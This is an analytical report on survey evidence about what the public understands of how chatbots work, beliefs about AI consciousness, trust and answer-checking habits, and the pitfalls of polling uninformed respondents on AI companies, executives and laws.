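| Vague, such as "process and produce text according to the instructions given" | 69.2% |
| Searches the internet or a database | 21.5% |
| Uses technical terms, such as tokenisation | 4.6% |
| Adapts to the user's habits | 4.6% |

These teachers described a search or a database only about half as often as people in the Searchlight survey did. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the teachers live in another country and came from schools the researchers could reach through their own contacts. But one would expect a difference in this direction if many people have no picture of the process until a survey offers them one. A teacher who gave a vague answer, such as "it processes my question", may also know roughly how ChatGPT works and have written that to save time.

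In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of American women who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information, participants also often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. People in the United States, Britain and Indonesia have all described something like a search engine, so this is probably the most common idea of how chatbots work among people who have one. Most people used search engines for years before they saw a chatbot, and both have a box for typing a question.

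Some quizzes about how chatbots work are less precise than they look, so small differences in scores mean little. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked some of its participants how language models typically select the next word. It listed "Always choose the most probable" and "choose one of the words with highest probabilities" as separate answers, although language models can do either, depending on their settings.

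### Whether people who use chatbots understand them better

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The evidence so far suggests that using chatbots teaches people little about how they work.

| Test | Chatbot or AI users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does when it responds (Searchlight) | 27% of regular users | 28% of all adults |
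| What a hallucination is (Searchlight) | 49% of users | 52% of non-users |
| What "LLM" stands for (YouGov) | 41% of daily users | 34% of all adults |

The three-point gap on hallucinations is well within sampling error. About 30% of the Searchlight sample used chatbots at least sometimes and 42% never had. For groups of that size, chance is an unlikely explanation only when the gap is about eight points or more, assuming the published margin accounts for weighting. Users may therefore know slightly more or slightly less than non-users, but they can't know much more.

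Frequent users did better on the question about how AI learns to write, and daily users were somewhat more likely to know what LLM stands for. Age could explain both results, because younger people use chatbots more and, in YouGov's survey, 60% of Gen Z (people born from about 1997) knew the abbreviation, compared with 18% of Baby Boomers. A pollster would have to compare users and non-users of the same age to separate the effect of use from that of age.

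It isn't surprising that using a chatbot teaches people so little about how it works. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, a chat interface presents a reply as finished text and hides the repeated predictions behind it. A correct answer looks the same on the screen whether it comes from a database or a language model. Users learn which prompts seem to work, but they draw contradictory conclusions. Some of the students in Seymour and colleagues' study made their prompts as detailed as possible because they thought more detail produced a better answer. Others kept their prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. The students had mostly learned by trial and error, or from friends and social media, and none mentioned guidance from the companies that make chatbots.

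Experience may still help in ways that multiple-choice questions don't measure. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Heavy users and people with a background in computer science treated it as an error and carried on. Novices tended to think the chatbot had done it of its own accord, and found it unsettling. Heavy users can evidently have a realistic idea of what went wrong without being able to describe tokens.

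Users also rate their own knowledge higher than non-users do. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), people rated whether they had good knowledge of language technologies on a scale from −2 to +2. Chatbot users averaged 0.06 and non-users −0.99. Some of this confidence may be justified, since 76% of non-users had no training in the subject, compared with 51% of users. But the survey didn't test anyone's knowledge, and Searchlight's results suggest a test would have found a smaller gap.

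Self-ratings are still somewhat informative. Lincroft and colleagues had 61 people try either PatchLens, the researchers' own interactive program that shows how a language model works, or another program of the same kind. The participants then took a 13-question quiz and rated how well they could explain each topic. Those who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 in the two groups. But the PatchLens group rated itself slightly higher than the other group and got fewer answers right, 57% compared with 67%. Either difference could be due to chance.

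Immediately after the tutorial, people across both groups averaged about 8 correct answers out of 13, where guessing would give about 3. They missed more than a third of the questions even though 52 of the 61 used generative AI at least several times a week and all had said they were at least moderately interested in how it works. The researchers didn't test them beforehand, so it is unclear how much they learned. Lincroft and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which people could blank out a word in a sentence and see which words a language model suggested for the gap. Similar interactive lessons improved people's understanding of three other topics, but scores on language models fell, both among people who took the lesson and among those who had no lesson.

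## Whether people believe chatbots have minds, and how beliefs affect trust and use

Researchers have also asked people whether chatbots think, feel or are conscious. In one early study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans in mid-2023 and found that 67% attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. The study led to headlines such as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. In a University of Waterloo announcement, Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

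The two-thirds figure in the headlines overstates how many participants thought ChatGPT was conscious. Participants rated it from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). A third chose 1, and the headline figure includes everyone else, so someone who chose 3 because nobody can be completely sure counts the same as someone who chose 100.

In a second study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 Americans in July and August 2024. A majority again saw some possibility of consciousness, with 43% choosing 1 and 57% choosing a higher number. But the median answer was 6 and the mean was 21.5. At most about 40% of participants can have chosen a number above 50, because with that median, a larger share would have pushed the mean above 21.5 however low the other answers were.

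It is also unclear whether a rating of 20 means that ChatGPT is slightly conscious or that there is a one-in-five chance that it is fully conscious. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues avoided this problem in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) by asking for probabilities. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

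| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The public's 5% is close to the median of 6 in Colombatto's second study. By the standard behind the two-thirds headline, one could also say that most AI researchers see some possibility of consciousness in today's AI, because at least half of them gave a probability of 1% or more. Most Americans in 2024 seem to have thought that AI probably wasn't conscious but didn't rule it out.

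There is no good evidence that belief in conscious chatbots grew between the two Colombatto studies. The share of respondents who chose 1, the lowest rating on the 100-point scale, rose by ten percentage points, which is more than chance would easily produce. But the second study added another task and excluded 82 people who failed attention checks. Careless respondents rarely choose exactly 1, so stricter screening alone could have raised that share.

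### Thinking and feeling

People are much more willing to say that a chatbot thinks than that it feels. Colombatto and her colleagues asked about ten abilities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking. For experience, they rated it below infants and animals but not below robots.

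Belief that AI has feelings was more common in a 2026 survey of people who use AI socially. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American "companion users", a group that made up 27% of adult internet users. The group includes people who use AI to amuse themselves, as well as those with an artificial boyfriend or girlfriend. YouGov recruited the respondents from online panels in May. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement about AI, and the share who trusted its information and advice "completely" or "quite a lot".

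| | Low AI usage | Moderate usage | High usage | All companion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capacity to think and reason | 33% | 54% | 76% | 60% |
| Understands me as a person | 14% | 36% | 61% | 43% |
| Makes moral judgments | 18% | 36% | 58% | 42% |
| Cares about my well-being | 12% | 29% | 53% | 36% |
| Trust its information and advice | 11% | 38% | 66% | 47% |

Rainie and Husser asked only companion users these questions, and other adults would presumably agree less often. Companion users are 27% of adult internet users, so the 36% of them who think that AI cares about them are about 10% of all adult internet users. The share of all adult internet users who think so is probably between 10% and 36%.

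Belief, trust and use rise together in the table, but it can't show which causes which. Long conversations may persuade people that a chatbot understands them. People who already feel understood may also come back more often, and loneliness may make people more likely both to feel understood and to keep coming back. The University of Waterloo's announcement reports that frequent ChatGPT users attributed more consciousness to it, but that doesn't establish the cause either.

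Some survey questions about feelings are too broad to be useful. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% of Americans agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Respondents who believe animals have feelings could agree without having any opinion about robots.

### Belief or habit

People often say that a chatbot "thinks" or "knows" something without meaning it literally, just as they might say that a car doesn't want to start. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly. The interviewees had no clear vocabulary for what a chatbot does, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking" and "reading". Some were clearly using these words as a shortcut,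 but the words seemed to add to other interviewees' confusion.

People's behavior can show whether they mean it literally when they say a chatbot has "read" something. Many interviewees assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they trusted its answer to match those pages and didn't open them. They evidently meant "read" more or less literally. A chatbot that searches the web does use those pages, but its summary can still be wrong.

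Other evidence suggests that talking about AI as if it had a mind can be a habit of speech. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. Such a user could agree that AI "understands me as a person" and mean only that it gives relevant replies. But habit doesn't explain every answer. The Imagining the Digital Future Center quotes one companion user who wrote, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am".

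The 60% who agree that AI can think and reason therefore include people who mean that it solves problems that require reasoning in humans and others who mean that it has an inner life. Surveys could separate these groups by asking whether it feels like anything to be the chatbot, as Dreksler and colleagues in effect did, or whether it would be wrong to insult it.

### What experts think

Survey researchers can mark "it looks up the exact answer in a database" as wrong, but they have no established correct answer about whether chatbots are conscious. Colombatto says that most experts deny that current AI could be conscious. Most of the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought it very unlikely. Their median probability was 1%, but the average was 12%, so some of them must have given much higher figures.

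The disagreement is partly about what consciousness is. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many of its parts at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who work on this theory, discuss Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the middle layers of a language model contain something similar. They see close parallels with conscious processing in people, but also key differences, including in the model's sense of self. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body would not count these parallels as evidence that the model is conscious.

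The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that no one, including experts, knows whether AI is conscious or soon will be. He points out that in 2017 Dehaene, a leading scientist of consciousness, and two collaborators argued that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes. So it can't be obvious that conscious AI is impossible, and a member of the public who gives it a 5% probability isn't making an error that a lesson on language models would correct.

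*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's emotional language and reflections on itself did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. Developers can train a model to use more or less of that kind of language, so such language is weak evidence of what, if anything, the model experiences.

### From the database idea to trust

Many people think a chatbot looks up its answers. The usual worry is that this makes them trust it too much, because they expect the answers to be correct, don't check them, and end up believing false ones. If this is right, teaching people how chatbots work should make them more careful.

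Some people in CNTI's interviews did reason this way. One interviewee in India described chatbots as "nothing but a library". Many assumed that an answer with sources must be good, and one American saw no need to check them because "you can always double check if you want to". But the interviewees also worried that chatbots used old information, and several had noticed out-of-date articles or sports schedules. Someone who pictures a library would naturally worry about this, so the same idea can make people more careful about dates but less careful about invented facts.

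Interviews can't show how common this is, and neither can national figures on trust. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45% trusted it not much or not at all. A similar share, 45%, chose the database in the Searchlight survey, but the people who trust AI and the people who chose the database could be mostly the same or entirely different. To find out, a pollster would have to compare trust among those who chose the database and those who chose word prediction.

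Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 51% of college graduates trusted AI's information completely or quite a lot, compared with 43% of people without a four-year degree. Graduates know more about how language models work, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance produced trust. The evidence is indirect, however, because graduates differ from other people in many ways besides what they know about AI, and the gap is only just larger than chance would easily produce.

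### Who checks the answers

Among chatbot users, 35.5% rarely or never check answers that sound confident, 35% sometimes do and 30% regularly do, according to F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026). Yet 89.5% said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. People tend to exaggerate how often they do what they think they should, so the true rate of checking may be even lower. F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April, of whom more than 1,000 used chatbots. The company sells security software, so it has an interest in making chatbots look risky.

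When asked why they didn't check answers, 37.5% of respondents said they had no reliable source to check against, and 34% said the answer already looked good enough. On another question, 47% said they didn't question a response further if it sounded right. These were the most common reasons, and they had little to do with databases. Even someone who knows that a chatbot predicts words could easily accept an answer because it sounds fluent and plausible. CNTI's interviewees also tended to check only when an answer conflicted with what they already believed or when a lot depended on it.

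F-Secure claims that people don't check chatbots' answers more when the subject is more sensitive, but it gives no figures for checking by subject. CNTI's researchers have better evidence that people do, having watched them confirm legal information with government websites and law firms, although the group was small and knew it was being watched.

Among people who used chatbots for many kinds of task, 41% rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 26% of those who used them only for certain kinds. F-Secure offers two explanations and acknowledges that it can't tell from its survey which is right. Wide use may lead people to trust the tool in general instead of judging each answer, or people who don't check may be more comfortable using it for everything. Both groups may also be behaving sensibly, if those who use chatbots widely have mostly received good answers.

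Some of the ways people check chatbots' answers are weak. About a fifth of those who checked asked the same chatbot again, and the most common method among CNTI's interviewees was to compare two chatbots. F-Secure objects that a second answer from the same model isn't independent evidence. Asking again won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, but it may expose one that it makes only sometimes, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

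People's confidence that they can spot false information may matter more than their beliefs about how chatbots work. In a Pew survey reported by Good Morning America, 56% of people who got health information from chatbots were confident they could tell true from false. Such people have little reason to check a chatbot's answers. Bad experiences don't necessarily change this. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered receiving inaccurate information at least once, but they kept using chatbots, and few could describe a specific case.

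### Whether trust leads to false beliefs

Trusting a chatbot without checking its answers does harm only if they are wrong often enough. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this for political information in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In their survey of 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate. People who found them inaccurate may have stopped using them, so this figure may overstate how accurate a typical voter would consider them.

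The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then randomly assigned 1,147 other people to research political topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements before and after. Researching the topics increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26 in the units of the researchers' model. The difference in this effect between chatbot and search engine users was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

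Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that using the chatbots left people no worse informed than using a search engine did. The evidence doesn't cover subjects where models are more likely to invent things, such as obscure court cases. But on widely discussed topics, people can misunderstand how a chatbot works, trust it anyway and still learn mostly true things.

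### Whether belief in a mind makes people follow advice

The University of Waterloo's announcement suggested that people who believe AI is conscious might trust it more and rely on it too much. Colombatto and her colleagues tested this in their second study. Each of the 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. But this advice came from earlier participants, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

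When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to switch. Ratings of consciousness had a weak negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in how often people took it, while ratings of intelligence had a strong positive correlation.

Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (correlation 0.25). What people say about trust can therefore differ from what they do with an answer, which is a reason to be cautious about every survey figure on trust. The researchers measured beliefs but didn't change them, so even the strong link with intelligence may not be causal. Getting good answers from ChatGPT could lead someone both to rate it as intelligent and to take its advice.

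The study also dealt with population figures, an unusually dry subject. It can't rule out that believing a chatbot cares may matter much more when someone asks it whether to leave their husband. Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 39% sometimes told AI things they wouldn't tell other people. The share was 53% among heavy users and 14% among light users.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

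The best way to test whether understanding changes behaviour is to teach a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest. The experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, come close to this. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, and a fourth group watched none. All three videos had the same introduction and the same short explanation of how language models learn from data. One then presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions.

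In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 Americans without a background in computing took part and then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Result |
|---|---|
| Mental capacities of language models | 2.76 after the companion video, 2.40 in the other groups |
| Trust in their output | 4.77 after the tool video, 4.31 after the companion video, in between for the other groups |
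| Confidence in getting them to do what one wants | 5.15 after the machine video, 4.70 without a video |
| Overall feelings about them | 4.98 after the machine video, 4.48 without a video |

The machine video didn't make people noticeably less trusting of language models than those who saw no video, and it made them like the models more. It also didn't lower their ratings of the models' mental capacities, perhaps because the ratings for emotions were already low. The companion video raised ratings of mental capacities but led to less trust than the tool video, which again suggests that seeing more of a mind in a chatbot doesn't by itself make people trust it more.

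The second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, measured behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, they saw a response from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving was possible and then that it was banned. The researchers counted participants as relying on Theta when their answer matched its answer.

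Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups differed by only about two percentage points. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself.

| Agreement with Theta | Machine video | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent responses | 87% | 85% |
| Self-contradictory responses | 57% | 62% |
| Difference | 30 points | 23 points |

Explaining how chatbots work therefore made people slightly better at reacting to a visible flaw. It could hardly have helped them with a wrong answer that made sense, because such an answer contains no sign that it is wrong. The researchers had picked questions that few people could answer, and participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right (80% versus 71%), although that difference could be due to chance.

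These effects are small and may not last. Participants watched one video and answered the questions minutes later, with nothing at stake. Theta also contradicted itself far more often than a real chatbot does. Comparing the machine video with no video is a fair test of whether that video changed anything. But all three videos explained how models learn, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence about the value of knowing how chatbots work.

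People may also learn from getting bad answers. Among those who saw the companion video, participants who had already used Theta gave language models lower ratings for abilities such as reasoning (5.41) than those who hadn't yet used it (5.83). The same happened after the tool video, but there was no clear effect across all groups combined. A smaller change, such as different wording, may have no effect. Stone gave people news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and the wording made no difference to the minds people attributed to the models.

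### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

People who know less about AI may be keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this pattern across several studies. They suggest that AI seems more magical to people who don't understand it, and that this awe makes it attractive. The correlation can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less keen to use it, but the machine video made people more positive about language models and more confident in using them. Willingness to use AI is also different from actual use, and in the Searchlight survey, regular chatbot users knew roughly as much as everyone else about how AI responds.

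People also use AI without trusting it much. In a February poll, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% had used it despite having little or no trust in it (63 + 58 − 100). F-Secure similarly found that 84% of people who used chatbots at least weekly had two or more concerns about them.

Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots. Among the 280 non-users in F-Secure's survey, 43% said they didn't trust chatbots, almost as many said they saw no need for them, and only 18% said they didn't know how to use one. Of those who gave only distrust as their reason, 70% said they still wouldn't use a chatbot if it came with a strong security guarantee, compared with 51% of those who gave only lack of need. Each group had just over 70 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 34 points.

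## What opinions are worth when respondents know little

The political scientist Philip Converse came up with the idea of the non-attitude, an answer from someone who had no opinion before being asked. He thought people made up such answers to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Smith (1981) describes the evidence for this idea in *Nonattitudes*. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

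Many people switched sides between surveys, but the totals barely changed. Answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that some respondents had a fixed opinion and the others picked an answer at random each time.

If he was right, the amount of switching reveals how many people had no opinion. Suppose a share *a* has a fixed opinion and everyone else in effect tosses a coin. The share *s* who take the same side twice is then

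$$s = a + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

so *a* is 2*s* − 1. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice. That makes *s* 0.65 and *a* 0.30, which leaves 70% with no opinion.

Several researchers reanalysed the same data and blamed the questions instead. One question asked whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business. Someone who wants private power companies and public housing could answer either way, depending on which came to mind first. Smith concludes that opinions range by degrees from firm to nonexistent, so 70% is probably too high.

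### Opinions on things that don't exist

Pollsters can test whether people give opinions on things they know nothing about by asking about something invented. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such act existed, but a third gave a firm answer, according to a University of Cincinnati article, *Vanity Fair* (2019). In a later experiment by Bishop's team, offering a "don't know" option cut the share giving an opinion from around 30% to 10%, according to Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*. When YouGov asked the British public about the invented act, 9% wanted to repeal it and 9% to keep it (Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*).

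Andersen and colleagues ran a similar test online in August 2019. They asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether they had a mostly positive or mostly negative opinion of various organisations, six of which were invented. Half the respondents saw a "don't know" button. The other half could skip a question by clicking "continue", but were not told this.

| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" button | Gave an opinion, with the button |
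|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 40% | 8% |

The button and the name both made a large difference. "Environmental Court" suggests what the organisation does, while "Herbert Schmaar Foundation" suggests almost nothing. Without the button, 69% were positive about the court and 17% negative. Those respondents were probably rating environmental protection. They didn't think for long, since the average answer to these questions took about three seconds and faster answers were more likely to contain an opinion.

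The names "Anthropic" and "Dario Amodei" give few clues by themselves. But when a question is about the heads of AI companies, someone who has never heard of Amodei can answer with their opinion of AI or of rich technology executives.

### Ratings of AI companies and executives

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that about three-quarters of young Americans don't trust Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The figure comes from a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of just over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, the pollsters asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and named nine executives. TechSpot reports that 24% trusted Amodei, and that the shares ranged from 35% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 19% for Alex Karp of Palantir.

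Wherever both outlets give a figure for the same person, "trust" and "don't trust" add up to 100%, so the poll apparently counted nobody as unsure. But in April, half of American adults had told Verasight that they weren't familiar with Amodei, and another quarter were neutral about him, which leaves about a quarter with an opinion either way. Young adults may know him somewhat better, but hardly well enough for three-quarters of them to have judged him untrustworthy.

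Respondents can reasonably say they "don't trust" a stranger without meaning that they "distrust" them. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) keeps the poll's wording in its headline but then says that roughly 70% "distrust" Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Wilkins's headline describes the same answers as hatred.

Navigator Research's polls let respondents decline to rate an executive. Its *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) collects results from several national surveys, and three of the people covered in those surveys are also covered in the Generation Lab poll.

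| | Favourable (Navigator) | Unfavourable (Navigator) | Neither (Navigator) | "Don't trust" (Generation Lab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 31% | 56% | 13% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 31% | 52% | 17% | 71% |
| Peter Thiel | 8% | 23% | 69% | 79% |

Thiel, the chairman of Palantir, is one of the least trusted people in one poll, but fewer than a quarter of respondents view him unfavourably in Navigator's. For Musk and Zuckerberg, the shares who gave an unfavourable rating or no rating add up to 69%, almost exactly the share who don't trust them. For Thiel, they add up to 92%, so some people who don't know him must have chosen "trust". The comparison is rough, because Navigator surveyed adults of all ages, in three different months, and asked about favourability rather than trust. But the results are what one would expect if most people without an opinion chose "don't trust".

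Respondents may have answered this way because they dislike AI. Gallup found that in 2026, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Amodei also thinks the distrust is general. The News International quotes him calling it "fundamentally a crisis of trust", rooted in decades of scepticism towards large institutions. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the narrow range of the results supports it. Only six points separate him from Musk, who is far better known, and for very different things.

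Offering a "not sure" option can make a large difference to a poll's results. The Generation Lab (2026) included one in a February poll about possible presidential candidates, and as many as 79% of respondents chose it for a single politician.

Allowing people to say they don't know creates a different problem for net scores, which subtract unfavourable ratings from favourable ones. Thiel's net score in Navigator's survey is −14, better than −20 for Jeff Bezos, −21 for Zuckerberg and −25 for Musk, but only because so few people rated him. Among those who rated each man, 26% viewed Thiel favourably, compared with 36% or 37% for the other three.

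Asking about the whole industry avoids the problem of unfamiliar names. In July 2026, Navigator found that 23% of people in closely contested House districts viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably, so all but 12% had an opinion. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) likewise asked about the leaders of major AI companies as a group. People can answer such questions sincerely without knowing any names, but their answers can't show how they view any one company.

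The wording can still be slanted. In the same July poll, 65% agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics. This statement combines at least four claims, and someone who believes only one of them may still prefer it to a statement praising the executives. Since 65% also disliked AI companies in general, the question may have measured little more than that dislike.

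How pollsters label answers also matters. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but this 63% includes the 27% who said they trust it "a little". The rise in the share who don't trust it at all, from 27% to 36% in nine months, is more informative.

### Asking only people who know the brand

YouGov's AI Index excludes people who haven't heard of a brand, and its results are much more favorable. On its measure of general impression, ChatGPT scores 22.4, Claude 15.2 and the average AI brand 10.4. YouGov's brand scores normally subtract negative answers from positive ones, so among people who know these products, more like them than dislike them. This is compatible with Navigator's 65%, because people can like a chatbot and still dislike the industry that makes it.

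People can know a product's name without having an opinion of it. Claude's satisfaction score is 62.5, higher than Gemini's 56.0 or ChatGPT's 55.0, yet it scores lower than both on whether people would recommend it. This is probably because satisfaction scores come from people who use the product, while many people who have only heard of Claude have no view of it. Their neutral answers pull its other scores towards zero. If more people learn Claude's name from the news without trying it, those scores could fall without anyone changing their mind.

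Anthropic's 15th place in the Axios Harris ranking likewise reflects only the views of people who know the company. That same year, about three-quarters of young adults didn't trust its chief executive, and both results can be right. Axios also reported that Republicans and Democrats in the ranking rated Anthropic within a point of each other, while Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did. But Democrats are about 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. Republicans who have heard of it may follow technology more closely than other Republicans, so the small gap is a poor guide to how the two parties would rate the company if everyone knew it.

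An invented example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 500 have never heard of a certain chief executive, 180 trust her, 120 distrust her and 200 have heard of her but have no view. If a pollster forces everyone to choose, and nine in ten of the 700 people without a view pick "don't trust", the number who appear to distrust her rises to 750.

| What the pollster does | Trust | Distrust or "don't trust" | No opinion | Possible headline |
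|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers "never heard of her" and "no opinion" | 18% | 12% | 70% | Most people have no opinion of AI boss |
| Forces a choice | 25% | 75% | none | Three-quarters don't trust AI boss |
| Asks only those who have heard of her | 36% | 24% | 40% | AI boss more trusted than distrusted |

Each person holds the same view in all three rows. The forced choice is the least stable, because it depends mostly on which answer people without a view happen to pick. If half of them chose "trust", 53% of the public would appear to trust her.

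Offering "no opinion" is usually the best of the three methods, but it loses some real opinions because many people who choose it are torn between two answers. Smith reports that in the American election surveys of 1956 and 1960, between a third and two-fifths of those who took no side were ambivalent. A pollster can separate ambivalent people from uninformed ones by offering "I can't decide" and "I don't know enough" as different answers.

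### Laws that few people have heard of

Questions about AI laws have the same problem, except that respondents can often guess from a law's name what it does. In 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a test that used two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation. Between 26% and 31% of Americans offered an opinion. Smith explains that many supported the Monetary Control Act because they opposed inflation and wrongly thought the act would curb it. The act was about bank regulation.

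The same thing could easily happen with the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in hiring or housing. Chatbots are the kind of AI people most often think of first, so many would wrongly assume that the act regulates them. Someone who knows how ChatGPT predicts the next word could make this mistake as easily as anyone else.

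*Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study, found that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer had just asked how interested they were, presumably because they felt they ought to have a view.

If a bill's name doesn't indicate what it does, respondents have to rely on the pollster's description. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Earlier that month, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,018 likely Californian voters about the bill. AIPI worked with an economist who opposed it, which is a good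 safeguard against a slanted description, but anyone who first learned of the bill from the poll could still give only a first impression.

AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives a ratio in its title, but the ratio doesn't show how many people had no view. It would be the same if 50% of voters supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 30% were unsure, or if 10% supported it, 4% opposed it and 86% were unsure.

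### The case for listening anyway

People can know what they want without knowing how to get it. In Smith's example, someone who opposes minimum wages on principle can reject an increase without knowing the current rate, and someone who wants to redistribute income can support one without knowing the rate either. Similarly, someone who thinks companies should pay for the harm their products do doesn't need to know how a chatbot generates its answers to conclude that the company behind it should pay when it gives dangerous medical advice.

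Democracies already rely on this division of labour. Voters who couldn't design a bridge can still demand safe ones, and legislators hire engineers to work out the details. Waiting until the public understands AI would in practice leave decisions to the people who understand it now, many of whom work for AI companies or own shares in them. It would also give more weight to men and to people with postgraduate degrees, who do better on tests of AI knowledge but may not share everyone else's interests. A call-centre worker who knows nothing about language models may have more at stake than someone who builds them.

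Defenders of public opinion also point out that averages can be reliable even when individuals aren't. If people without an opinion answer at random, their answers cancel out. Suppose 30% of the public have firm views on a bill and oppose it by 60% to 40%, while the other 70% toss a coin. Opposition is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50%, or 53%, which is lower than the 60% among people with firm views but still a majority.

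Opinion on some AI policies has been steady. The University of Maryland found that in 2024, 83% of Americans wanted mandatory labels on publicly shared deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and the share has since changed by only three points.

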